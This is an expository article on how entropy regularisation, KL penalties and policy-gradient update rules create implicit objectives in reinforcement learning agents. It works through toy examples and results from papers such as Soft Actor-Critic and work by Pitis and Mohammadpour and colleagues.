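# How entropy regularisation and gradient ascent shape what reinforcement learning agents learn to do

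## Reward, entropy and implicit objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Although the agent is usually described as learning to maximise reward, many working algorithms add a bonus for acting unpredictably, which their designers include to help exploration or steady the training. Even without this bonus, the rule that updates the agent may favour one good solution over another that earns just as much. The bonus and the update rule can both affect what the trained agent does, though neither is part of the stated task.

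### States, actions and return

Suppose a robot at a junction has to reach its charging dock. Its current situation is its *state*, and at the junction it has two *actions*. It can roll straight into the dock, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or enter a hall, which gives no reward. The hall is another state, with two doors. Both doors lead to the dock, and going through either one gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

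A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. This robot's policy consists of two numbers: p, the probability of going straight to the dock, and q, the probability of taking the left door once in the hall. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.9, the direct route has a return of 1 and the route through the hall has a return of 0.9, so the best policy sets p to 1. The value of q does not affect the return. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) point out in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that a standard problem of this kind always has at least one policy without randomness that earns the highest possible return from every state, so reward alone never requires the agent to be unpredictable.

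A *policy gradient* method stores the policy in adjustable parameters and changes them in the direction that raises expected return. Suppose a single parameter θ sets p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected return is 0.9 + 0.1p, and its slope with respect to θ is 0.1p(1 − p), or 0.025 when p is 0.5. The robot doesn't have this formula, so it has to estimate the slope from experience. Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action by the return that followed. At p = 0.5, an episode that goes straight to the dock contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and an episode through the hall contributes −0.5 × 0.9 = −0.45. These average to the correct slope of 0.025, but each estimate is about twenty times as large in magnitude. Subtracting a baseline of 0.95 from the return removes the variation in this example, because both kinds of episode then contribute exactly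 0.025. Algorithms that learn such a baseline, or a value for each action, alongside the policy are called *actor-critic* methods, where the policy is the actor and the learned value estimate is the critic.

The slope also shrinks as the policy becomes more certain, falling to about 0.001 at p = 0.99. The *natural policy gradient* corrects for this by measuring step size by the change in the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters. In this example, the corrected slope is 0.1 at every value of p. The ordinary and natural gradients both push p towards 1, but at different speeds, and in a larger problem they can produce quite different policies along the way.

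### Entropy and temperature

*Policy entropy* measures how spread out the action probabilities are in a state:

$$H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\ln \pi(a|s)$$

A fair choice between two actions has entropy ln 2, about 0.69. A 90/10 split has entropy 0.33, and a deterministic choice has entropy 0. The maximum rises with the number of actions, reaching ln 4 (about 1.39) when four are equally likely. When actions are continuous, as with the torque on a motor, an integral replaces the sum and entropy can be negative. A uniform choice has entropy 0.69 over an interval of length 2 and −0.69 over an interval of length one half. The sign matters when entropy counts towards the return, because the agent then gains or loses a little at every step just by continuing.

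The *entropy-regularised return* adds entropy to the reward at every step the agent visits:

$$J_\tau(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(r_t + \tau H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\right]$$

The *temperature* τ sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. At τ = 0, the objective is the ordinary return. As τ rises, the best policy gives up more reward for more randomness, with action probabilities proportional to exp(value of the action / τ). Only the ratio of τ to the reward scale matters. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) note in *Soft Actor-Critic* that one can drop τ by dividing every reward by it. A temperature that is negligible in one task can therefore dominate in another where rewards are a hundred times smaller. Small entropy bonuses also add up over long tasks. If an agent chooses evenly between two actions at every step forever, with γ = 0.99 and τ of only 0.01, its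 discounted entropy bonuses total 0.69, more than two thirds of the robot's reward for docking.

### Entropy as a cost and as a reward

An algorithm can use entropy in two places, and the choice decides whether entropy can change where the agent goes. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, supply the names. An *entropy cost* enters only when the algorithm updates the policy in the current state. It pushes the probabilities in that state apart from certainty and adds nothing to the value of any later state. An *entropy reward* enters the value of future states as well, so an action gains value if it leads to places where the policy is random. In a policy gradient update the cost version reads

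$$\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\big(\text{task rewards from } t \text{ onwards}\big) + \tau\,\nabla_\theta H(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_t))$$

and the reward version puts the later entropies, each times τ, into the bracket along with the task rewards.

With an entropy cost at τ = 0.2, the hall is still worth 0.9 and the dock is still worth 1. The robot becomes less decisive and goes straight to the dock about 62% of the time, and the dock remains the more likely choice however high τ goes. With an entropy reward at the same τ, the free choice between two doors also has value. This raises the hall's value to 0.9 × (1 + 0.2 × 0.69), or about 1.02, which beats the dock, and the robot goes straight to the dock only 47% of the time. The hall becomes the more likely choice once τ passes 0.16, even though the task is unchanged.

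Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, call the cost version "naive" and the reward version "proper". Their ground is mathematical: the cost version is not a correct gradient of the entropy-regularised return, because it leaves out how an action now affects entropy later. They compare the penalty on certainty to a charge for mental effort, where the naive update counts the effort of the present decision and ignores the effort which that decision will bring. The labels are right if the entropy-regularised return is what one wants to maximise. If one wants the robot in its dock, the "naive" version comes closer here. (Experiments that compare the two on real control tasks come later.)

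Yu and colleagues warn against treating the penalty as a one-step entropy reward. Such a reward would increase with the entropy of the state that an action leads to, so it could still favour the hall over the dock. The penalty at the junction, however, is the same whichever way the robot then turns.

An entropy cost can affect later choices indirectly, through the randomness it causes. If one of the two doors opened onto a staircase, a robot trained with the cost would sometimes take that door, so it would earn less on average from the hall, and the critic would lower its estimate of the hall's value. This effect comes from lost task reward and steers the agent away from places where acting randomly reduces that reward, whereas the entropy reward draws the agent towards places where it can act randomly.

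### What makes an objective implicit

An *implicit objective* is a preference that an agent learns in training although the designer did not state it as part of the task. It can come from a term added for another purpose. The robot's designer added entropy to the return so that the robot would explore both routes, and as a result the robot learned to prefer the hall. Somebody reading the code would easily find the entropy term, but might not notice that it still affects the robot's behaviour once exploration is no longer needed.

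Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) show in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* why designers add an entropy term and how they can keep it out of the final objective. They call the return at τ = 0 the "true objective" and treat entropy as an aid to reaching it. They used a 5 × 5 grid with a smaller reward in one corner and a larger one in another, and computed the gradient exactly to rule out noise. Gradient ascent still settled on a sub-optimal policy from about a quarter of random starting points. When they added an entropy term and reduced it over the course of training, none of the runs did. Because the term was faded out, the final policy was optimised for reward alone. If τ stays well above zero to the end, the policy is optimised partly for entropy. The grid is tiny, so the experiment doesn't show how fast to fade the term in a harder problem.

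An implicit objective can also come from the update rule, even when no term in the code expresses it. In the two-door example, every value of q earns the same return, so the return does not determine the value that training ends with. If the robot computes its gradient exactly, q stays where it started. If it uses REINFORCE on sampled episodes without a baseline, each door it happens to take gains probability, and q wanders. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so learning about the junction can also shift the choice of doors. In each case the algorithm selects one of many equally good policies, and in larger problems it can systematically favour some of them over others. An entropy term with τ above zero removes this freedom by making the best policy unique.

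"Implicit objective" describes an agent's behaviour and the training that produced it. It does not mean that the agent represents the goal internally or pursues it. The policy of the robot that prefers the hall consists of two probabilities, and no part of it computes an entropy or compares the hall with the dock. The training program calculated the entropy, and that program is no longer running when the robot acts. Even when a critic explicitly estimates future entropy, the trained actor can run without it. A large network might come to contain something like a representation of such a goal, but testing this would require examining the network itself, because a preference for the hall would look the same from outside either way.

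### From REINFORCE to SAC and PPO

Entropy came into reinforcement learning through practical work on optimisation and through attempts to model human behaviour. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, added an entropy-maximising strategy to REINFORCE and found that it did especially well on tasks with a hierarchical structure. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, wanted to predict human behaviour from few examples. His principle was to choose the most random policy that matches the purposeful features of the observed behaviour, so as to assume as little as possible beyond them. "Causal" refers to information that arrives over time, so a decision may depend only on what the person has seen so far. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey presented the same principle for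 settings with interaction and feedback in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. In this line of work, entropy was part of the model of behaviour from the start and was meant to remain after training.

The practical line led to A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which Mnih, Badia and colleagues trained with many copies of the agent running in parallel (*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). They added an entropy term to the policy update because it discouraged "premature convergence to suboptimal deterministic policies", and credited the idea to Williams and Peng. The term is an entropy cost because it never enters the return, but *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains it as "rewarding entropy". Because the vocabulary is loose, readers have to check the update rule to find out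 which kind of term a paper means by "entropy bonus".

Soft actor-critic (SAC) belongs to the other line. Haarnoja and colleagues remark that earlier actor-critic methods used entropy as a regulariser "instead of maximizing the entropy", and they set out to maximise it. SAC's critic learns a *soft value*, the value of a state when future entropy counts as reward:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \tau \ln \pi(a|s)\big]$$

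Here Q(s,a) is the learned value of taking action a in state s. The average of −ln π is the entropy, so each state's value includes τ times the entropy there. The critic trains Q towards the immediate reward plus γ times the soft value of the next state, so the value of an action includes the entropy of the states it leads to. The actor moves its probabilities towards being proportional to exp(Q/τ). Entropy therefore affects both the critic's target and the actor's update. If it were removed from the critic's target alone, the actor would still favour entropy in the current state, but Q would no longer reward actions for leading to states with high entropy. SAC is also *off-policy*, meaning that it stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, so it needs much less data on robot-like control tasks.

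Choosing τ by hand is difficult when the reward scale is unknown, so later versions of SAC tune it during training. The designer sets a target entropy, and the algorithm raises τ when the policy's entropy is below the target and lowers it when the entropy is above. According to Yu and colleagues, the official implementation starts τ at 1.0, and it typically falls far below that. The agent's objective therefore changes during training, with entropy weighted heavily early on, while the agent is forming its habits.

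Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is closer to A3C. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, updates on that batch and then discards it. Its main feature is *clipping*, which ignores updates once an action's probability has moved too far from its earlier value. If PPO includes an entropy term, it is usually part of the loss function. Entropy can still change without such a term. *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026) lists unintended changes in entropy as a main risk of clipping and related constraints.

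### Entropy measured against a reference

A plain entropy term treats all actions alike and favours spreading probability over them evenly. Often the designer has a better starting point, such as a policy that already works tolerably well, and wants the agent to stay near it. The *KL penalty* (after Kullback and Leibler) charges the agent β times its divergence from such a reference policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\ln \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}$$

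With two actions and a uniform reference policy, the KL penalty is 0 for a 50/50 policy and 0.37 for a 90/10 policy. In general, a uniform reference over A actions gives a penalty of ln A − H, where H is the policy's entropy, so the penalty is negative entropy plus a constant. If the reference is instead 90/10, the penalty is 0.51 for a 50/50 policy and 0 for a policy that matches the reference. The penalty can therefore push a policy towards certainty or randomness, depending on the reference.

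The constant can change which policy is best unless every policy makes the same number of decisions. Under a KL penalty with a uniform reference, choosing between the doors with equal probability incurs no penalty, so the hall's value stays at 0.9 and the robot still prefers the dock, even if the penalty counts in the value of future states. Under the entropy reward, the same choice added 0.2 × 0.69 to the hall's value, which was the only reason the robot preferred the hall. Schulman and colleagues saw this effect on Atari games, where the constant "made a big difference" because adding a positive amount at every step encourages longer episodes.

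The effect of a divergence penalty also depends on whether the reference policy changes during training. Trust-region methods, a family related to PPO, measure divergence from the policy as it was just before each update. This limits the size of each step, but the divergence is zero once the policy stops changing, so it does not directly affect the final behaviour. A penalty for diverging from a fixed reference applies throughout training, so it changes which policy is best. In language model training, the fixed reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning, so the penalty makes staying close to that model's behaviour part of the objective.

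## The policy that maximises the entropy-regularised return

In a small task, one can calculate exactly which policy maximises the entropy-regularised return. When there is only one decision, entropy regularisation makes the agent choose the better action less reliably, but still more often than the worse one. Over several decisions, it can make the agent prefer a worse option.

### One decision

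Suppose a task has one state, where action *a* earns reward r_a and ends the episode. The agent needs probabilities π_a, adding up to 1, that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi_a r_a - \tau \sum_a \pi_a \ln \pi_a$$

Raising one probability means lowering another. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability between two actions gains nothing, so the slope of the objective has to be the same for every action. The slope with respect to π_a is r_a − τ ln π_a − τ. Setting this equal to a common constant and solving for π_a gives the Boltzmann policy:

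$$\pi_a = \frac{\exp(r_a/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(r_b/\tau)}$$

The policy that maximises the entropy-regularised return gives every action a positive probability. The slope of the entropy term grows without limit as π_a approaches zero, so raising a bad action's probability slightly above zero always increases the entropy term by more than it reduces the expected reward.

Taking logarithms of the formula shows that r_a − τ ln π_a equals τ ln Σ_b exp(r_b/τ), whichever action one picks. Averaged over the policy, the left side is expected reward plus τ times entropy. The highest achievable value is therefore

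$$V = \tau \ln \sum_b \exp(r_b/\tau)$$

which is known as the log-sum-exp. Substituting the same expression into the objective shows that any other policy falls short of V by exactly τ times its KL divergence from the Boltzmann policy, so the maximum is unique.

With rewards of 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the probabilities are 73% and 27%. The expected reward is 0.73 and the entropy is 0.58, which add up to the log-sum-exp value of 1.31. At τ = 0.1, the better action has a probability above 99.99% and the value is barely above 1. At τ = 10, the probabilities are 52% and 48%.

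The log-sum-exp is a softened maximum. It is at least the largest reward and at most τ ln|A| above it, where |A| is the number of actions, and it reaches this upper limit when all the actions are equally good. Unlike an ordinary maximum, it also depends on the rewards of the worse actions. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows that a small increase in one action's reward raises the soft value by that increase times the action's probability. In the example at τ = 1, increasing the worse action's reward from 0 to 0.1 raises the soft value by about 0.03, whereas the ordinary maximum would stay at 1.

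### Several decisions

A task with several decisions reduces to a chain of one-decision problems. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work through the derivation for τ = 1 and a fixed number of steps. At the last step the agent faces the problem above, so the value of each final state is a log-sum-exp of its rewards. At the step before, each action earns its own reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. This total takes the place of r_a, and the same argument applies again. Working backwards to the start gives the soft Bellman equations, here with τ written in:

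$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

$$V(s) = \tau \ln \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$$

$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\tau\big)$$

The ordinary Bellman equation uses the largest Q(s,a) instead of the log-sum-exp. For the robot at the junction with τ = 0.2, the soft equations give the 47% chance of going straight to the dock.

If the task has no last step, one can find V by starting from any guess and applying the equations repeatedly. The log-sum-exp never widens the largest gap between two guesses, and discounting shrinks that gap by a factor of γ each round. All guesses therefore converge on the same values. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error a hundredfold.

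This argument requires γ to be below 1. Pitis gives an example where it fails, with a single state and two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 10 and halves the return that follows, while the risky action gives a reward of −25 and doubles it. Without entropy regularisation, the agent always takes the safe action and its return is 20. Once τ exceeds about 2.6, the equations have no finite solution, because the Boltzmann policy always gives the risky action some probability and the doubling then compounds.

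The bonus rewards only the randomness of the agent's own choices. Gleave and Toyer explain that if it also rewarded the entropy of chance events in the environment, the agent would gain by choosing actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

When the environment is deterministic and γ = 1, the maximising policy follows each complete path with probability proportional to exp(total reward / τ), because the intermediate values cancel when the action probabilities along the path are multiplied. In effect, the agent makes a single choice among all complete paths. If many equally good paths lead to a destination, each adds to the probability of going there.

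### How the worse route can win

Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms, with no discounting. The first room has one action, which gives a reward of 1. The second has four actions, each giving a reward of 0.5. An agent that maximises reward goes to the first room.

With an entropy reward, the first room still has value 1, because a single action has no entropy. The second room has value τ ln(4 exp(0.5/τ)), or 0.5 + τ ln 4, which exceeds 1 when τ is above 0.5/ln 4, about 0.36. Comparing total path weights gives the same threshold, since the second room has four paths of weight exp(0.5/τ) and the first has one of weight exp(1/τ).

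With an entropy cost, the critic assigns the second room its average task reward, which is 0.5 however the agent chooses among the four actions. At the entrance, the agent therefore always compares 1 with 0.5. The table gives the probability of choosing the better room under each version.

| τ | Entropy reward | Entropy cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 92% |
| 0.36 | 50% | 80% |
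| 0.5 | 40% | 73% |
| 1 | 29% | 62% |
| 10 | 21% | 51% |

As τ rises, the cost version approaches a 50/50 choice between the rooms, and the reward version approaches a uniform choice among the five paths. The cost version never falls below 50% here because acting randomly inside a room loses no reward, unlike in the hall with the staircase.

The difference between noise and a reversed preference matters if the designer removes the noise after training by making the agent always take its most probable action. An agent trained with the entropy cost then chooses the better room at every τ in the table and earns 1. An agent trained with the entropy reward at τ = 0.5 always chooses the worse room and earns 0.5, less than the average of about 0.70 it earned while acting randomly.

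Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*, analyse a similar task in which all the routes earn the same reward. One action finishes directly, and another leads to a state with *n* actions. Entropy adds τ ln n to that state's value, and the agent takes the direct route with probability 1/(n + 1). This probability doesn't depend on the temperature, so with nine actions in the second state, the agent takes the direct route 10% of the time even if τ is one millionth. The agent loses no reward, but the number of actions alone determines how often it takes the direct route. Mohammadpour et al. call the general tendency a "gravitation towards regularization". The next section discusses the separate question of whether an agent ought to value having options.

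### Reward scale and added constants

Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best for reward alone, but it raises tenfold the temperature τ at which an entropy reward reverses a preference. If the rooms gave rewards of 10 and 5 instead of 1 and 0.5, the reversal would come at a τ of 3.6 instead of 0.36. At τ = 0.5, the agent would choose the better room 99.98% of the time, up from 40%. Pitis concludes that in language-model training, only the ratio between the scale of a learned reward and the weight on the KL penalty affects the optimum, so tuning both is redundant.

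*Potential shaping* is one change to the reward that leaves the soft-optimal policy the same. The designer picks any function Φ of the state that is zero wherever the task ends, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a path these additions cancel, except for the term for the starting state. Every action in a state therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the Boltzmann probabilities don't change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, at a fixed temperature, two reward functions give the same soft-optimal policy only if they differ by potential shaping and by changes that leave each action's expected immediate reward the same. Rescaling the reward therefore generally changes the policy.

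Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the best policy in a task that never ends, with or without entropy regularisation, because every policy gains the same total. In a task that can end, such a constant can change the best policy even without an entropy term. The entropy term adds a further reward at each step until the episode ends, worth between 0 and τ ln|A| when actions are discrete. A designer who penalises each step to make the agent finish sooner therefore has to consider how many actions the agent has.

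Mohammadpour and colleagues show how abruptly the balance can tip. Their example is a state with one action that leaves and *n* actions that loop back to the same state. Every action has reward r, which is negative, and there is no discounting. Solving the soft Bellman equation gives

$$V = r - \tau \ln\big(1 - n\,e^{r/\tau}\big)$$

and a probability of leaving of 1 − n exp(r/τ) at each step. With four loops and a cost of 1 per step, the agent leaves after about two steps on average at τ = 0.5, and after about 24 at τ = 0.7. Once τ reaches 1/ln 4, or about 0.72, the entropy from choosing among the loops pays for the step in full and V is no longer finite. Discounting makes the value finite again, but the agent can still stay far too long.

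Another test used a grid with an adjustable number of dimensions. The agent starts in one corner, receives a reward of −1 per step and finishes on reaching the opposite corner. Each action moves it up or down in one dimension, so a grid with *n* dimensions has 2n actions. With τ = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, the expected episode length became very large above six dimensions. The example with loops suggests why. Choosing evenly among the 12 actions of a six-dimensional grid earns an entropy bonus of 0.4 × ln 12, or 0.99 per step, just below the step penalty. With the 14 actions of a seven-dimensional grid, the bonus rises to 1.06, so the agent gains more from wandering than it loses, even though the penalty and temperature are the same.

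### Duplicated actions

Giving a robot two buttons that do the same thing doesn't affect the best policy for reward alone, but it can affect the policy that maximises the entropy-regularised return. If a state's only action has value r, replacing it with *k* identical copies raises the state's value from r to τ ln(k exp(r/τ)), or r + τ ln k. This makes the agent more inclined to head for that state, even though it can do nothing new there. If the state also has other actions, the agent is as likely to choose one of the copies as it would be to choose a single action whose value is higher by τ ln k.

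*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates the effect with three actions, two of which lead to the same state and the third to a different one. Maximising the entropy of the action makes all three equally likely, so the agent reaches the first state two thirds of the time. If the entropy term is meant to encourage exploration, it would be better for the agent to reach each state half the time.

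In language, almost every action has near-duplicates. Pitis considers a model choosing among eleven responses of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The Boltzmann policy gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91%. The value of the one distinct response would have to be higher by τ ln 10, or about 2.3τ, for it to be as likely as the paraphrases combined. One remedy, borrowed from economics, is to group similar actions, choose a group first and then choose within it, though someone has to decide which actions count as similar. Using a higher temperature for the choice between groups than for the choice within them weakens the advantage of a large group. If the temperature between groups is twice as high, the paraphrases' share falls to 76%.

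A KL penalty with a uniform reference removes part of the problem by replacing the sum inside the logarithm with an average. With this change, *k* copies of the only action are worth exactly r, and the room with four actions is worth 0.5 at every τ. The penalty doesn't help with the paraphrases, because a uniform reference over the eleven responses already gives the group a probability of 10/11.

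Mohammadpour and colleagues propose *decoupling*, which divides the temperature in each state by ln|A| so that the largest possible bonus is τ in every state with a choice. In the rooms example, the second room is then worth 0.5 + τ however many equal actions it has, so the preference always reverses at τ = 0.5. Decoupling stops the bias from growing with the number of actions, but a state with a choice still gains a bonus that a state without one cannot have. In the paper's own example with equal routes, the agent takes the direct route a third of the time after decoupling.

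They tried the change on a drug-design task where an agent builds a molecule by attaching fragments, and the number of available actions depends on what it has built so far. The baseline was soft Q-learning, which learns Q from the soft Bellman equation. The decoupled version earned a higher median reward throughout training and found many distinct high-reward molecules. They attribute the baseline's weaker results to a preference for passing through "hub" states with many actions. Earlier researchers left soft Q-learning out of their comparison on this task because it was unstable and favoured larger molecules, which fits that explanation. But reward and diversity are indirect evidence for it, and counting visits to the hub states would test it directly.

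### Units of continuous actions

When actions are continuous, entropy depends on the units. A uniform choice over an interval of width *w* has entropy ln *w*, so using units *c* times smaller adds ln *c* to the entropy of every policy. Mohammadpour and colleagues give the example of changing a robot's acceleration from metres per second squared to feet per minute squared, which multiplies the numbers by about 11,800 and adds 9.4 to the entropy for each action dimension. At τ = 0.1, the agent receives an extra 0.94 per dimension at each step for making the same movements.

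They argue that such a change should not alter the optimal policy, but that depends on the task. If the task never ends and every state has the same number of action dimensions, the extra amount is the same for all policies, so the optimum at a fixed τ does not change. In a task that can end, the extra amount acts like any other constant added to the reward and can change the optimum. Yu and colleagues note that negative entropy gives the agent a reason to finish early.

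A nonlinear change of scale has a wider effect than multiplication by a constant. An agent that chooses the logarithm of a speed uniformly will pick low speeds more often than one that chooses the speed itself uniformly. Each policy has the highest possible entropy in its own coordinates, so the choice of coordinates can change the optimal policy even in a task of fixed length.

Automatic tuning of τ reintroduces a dependence on the units of the actions. The usual target entropy in SAC is minus the number of action dimensions. For a single action between −0.005 and 0.005, the target is −1, but the highest possible entropy is ln 0.01, or about −4.6. (Mohammadpour and colleagues give −2, which is the base-ten logarithm, but the conclusion is the same.) The policy can never reach the target, so the tuning rule raises τ without limit. In their experiments on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard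 set of simulated robot tasks, an unreachable target drove τ very high and learning failed.

Their alternative places the target a fixed fraction of the way from the entropy of a nearly deterministic policy to that of a uniform one. They treat a uniform distribution of width 0.001 as nearly deterministic and recommend a fraction of 0.77. For an action between −1 and 1, this gives a target of about −1.06, close to the usual target. For the narrow range, the target is about −5.1, which the policy can reach.

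### How much reward the agent can lose

For discrete actions, there is a simple limit on the reward that the entropy term can cost. Let J(π) be the ordinary return of a policy and H̄(π) the discounted sum of its entropies. Entropy is between 0 and ln|A| at every step, so H̄ is between 0 and ln|A|/(1 − γ). Let π\* be the best policy for reward alone, and π_τ the best policy with entropy included. Then

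$$J(\pi^*) \le J(\pi^*) + \tau \bar H(\pi^*) \le J(\pi_\tau) + \tau \bar H(\pi_\tau) \le J(\pi_\tau) + \frac{\tau \ln|A|}{1-\gamma}$$

The first step holds because entropy is never negative, the second because π_τ maximises the entropy-regularised return, and the third because the policy's entropy in each state is at most ln|A|. The return lost, J(π\*) − J(π_τ), is therefore at most τ ln|A|/(1 − γ). With continuous actions, entropy can be negative, so the first step can fail.

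Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove a slightly tighter bound. They multiply all returns by 1 − γ, which turns a total into a weighted average per step, and measure entropy against a reference policy. On this scale, the loss is at most τ times the average divergence of the best policy from the reference. With a uniform reference, that divergence is ln|A| minus the best policy's average entropy. The bound is therefore lower when many actions tie for best, because the agent can choose randomly among them without losing reward.

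With four actions and τ = 0.01, the limit is 0.014 per step. Over a long horizon the total is much larger, at 1.4 when γ = 0.99 and 14 when γ = 0.999. If the task gives a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal, both totals are too large to rule out losing the entire reward.

The loss can come close to this limit. Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 1 and stop, or enter a room where it chooses forever among four actions that give no reward. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the entropy bonuses in the room total 1.39, or 1.37 after one step of discounting. Entering the room is therefore worth 0.37 more than taking the reward, even though each step there adds only 0.014. Because the temperature is so low, this difference is 37 times τ, and the Boltzmann policy takes the reward less than once in a million billion attempts.

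In many tasks the loss is far below the limit. For the single decision between rewards of 1 and 0 at τ = 0.1, the limit is 0.069 and the actual loss is about 0.00005. Müller and Cayci show that the loss eventually falls exponentially as τ shrinks, at a rate that depends on the task.

Lowering the temperature τ never reduces the true return of the optimal policy. Pitis proves this by comparing the optimal policies at two temperatures. The higher-temperature policy must have at least as much entropy, because otherwise swapping the two policies would increase the regularised return for at least one temperature. At the lower temperature, the lower-temperature policy achieves at least as high a regularised return with no more entropy, so it must earn at least as much reward. This result applies to optimal policies, which an algorithm may not find, as the grid experiment by Ahmed and colleagues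 showed.

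## Theoretical arguments for keeping the entropy term

Lowering the temperature never reduces the reward that the optimal policy earns, so a designer who keeps the entropy term until the end of training needs another reason to do so. One possible reason is that an agent ought to value having a choice. Another is that the designer may have got the rewards or the dynamics wrong, and a more random policy may then perform better. Entropy can also make training easier, but that only justifies using the term during training.

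### Entropy and expected utility

Maximising expected return follows expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from axioms about preferences between lotteries. Under their Independence axiom, an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B, provided the other 50% leads to the same outcome in both cases. Together with the other axioms, Independence implies that a lottery's value is the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities.

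The entropy bonus breaks this rule. In the hall, each door gives the robot a reward of 1. If a coin toss decided which door opened, the hall would be worth 1. But if the robot makes the same 50/50 choice itself, with τ = 0.2, the hall's soft value is 1.14, even though the outcomes and their probabilities are identical.

Removing the bonus while keeping the Boltzmann policy restores the averaging rule, but then gaining an extra option can make an agent worse off. Suppose τ = 1 and an agent's only action earns 1. If it gains a second action that earns 0, it takes that action 27% of the time and its average reward falls from 1 to 0.73. With the bonus included, the value rises from 1 to 1.31.

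### Axioms for chance and choice

Pitis reconciles the entropy bonus with expected utility by separating chance, the randomness that the environment imposes (such as a slipping wheel), from choice, the randomness in the agent's own selection of actions. He applies the Independence axiom only to chance, by restricting it to lotteries over "base prospects". Each base prospect is a starting state with a deterministic plan, so all the randomness comes from outside the agent.

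A further axiom, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank plans that begin with the same action in the same order as it ranks what follows that action. These requirements produce the familiar relation Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] for deterministic plans. Pitis assumes that this relation also holds when the agent will choose randomly in the next state, and the remaining axioms determine what V(s′) should be in that case.

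*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) requires that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depend only on the difference between their values, so adding a third action must not change the ratio. An agent that takes its best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random violates this condition. With two actions worth 1 and 0, it chooses them in the ratio 95 to 5. If it gains a third action worth 2, it chooses the first two equally often.

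IIA almost determines the policy. The probability ratio of *a* to *c* must equal the ratio of *a* to *b* times the ratio of *b* to *c*, so the function that converts value differences into ratios must convert sums into products. Pitis also requires better actions to have higher probabilities, and the only increasing functions that convert sums into products are exponentials, which give the Boltzmann policy. The argument goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. It needs at least three actions, because with two there is no third action to constrain the ratio.

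Pitis used the Tsallis family of entropies to test how far other measures of randomness depart from independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). He fixed the values of two actions at 1 and 0 and drew the other actions' values at random 500 times. Only the standard entropy always left the ratio of the two actions' probabilities unchanged.

Under a second condition, *Value IIA*, the probability of an action may depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed. Pitis also requires that improving an action never lower the value of the choice as a whole, and that the value of a set of actions not depend on the order in which they are added. The only formula for the lost value that satisfies all these conditions is −τ ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of the removed action.

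If four equally good actions are added one at a time, the first contributes its own value. The second has probability 1/2 when it is added and contributes a further τ ln 2, or about 0.69τ. The third has probability 1/3 and adds about 0.41τ, and the fourth has probability 1/4 and adds about 0.29τ. These three additions total τ ln 4, or about 1.39τ, which is the entropy bonus for choosing evenly among four actions.

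According to the theorem, with at least three actions and discounts below 1, an agent satisfies all these axioms if and only if, for some τ > 0, its policy is the Boltzmann policy and its values obey the soft Bellman equation. The axioms don't determine τ, so a designer can't use them to judge whether a particular entropy term is too large.

### What the axioms assume

The result depends heavily on Value IIA, which Pitis calls "a strong assumption". A designer can keep the Boltzmann policy without this assumption. For example, *mellowmax*, which results from a KL penalty with a uniform reference, replaces the sum in log-sum-exp with an average. It gives the same Boltzmann policy for a given set of action values but violates Value IIA.

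At τ = 0.5, the agent in the two-room example therefore prefers the worse room under the log-sum-exp and the better room under mellowmax. IIA for the policy allows either preference, but Value IIA makes the agent prefer the worse room.

An entropy cost also violates the value axioms, because the critic assigns each state its average task reward. If several actions are equally good, removing one doesn't lower the state's value, even though each one's probability depends on how many there are. Improving a bad action can also lower the average, since the agent then takes it more often. But the average is the reward the agent will get. The principle that adding options never lowers a state's value is reasonable for an agent that can ignore bad options, but a Boltzmann agent can't ignore them completely.

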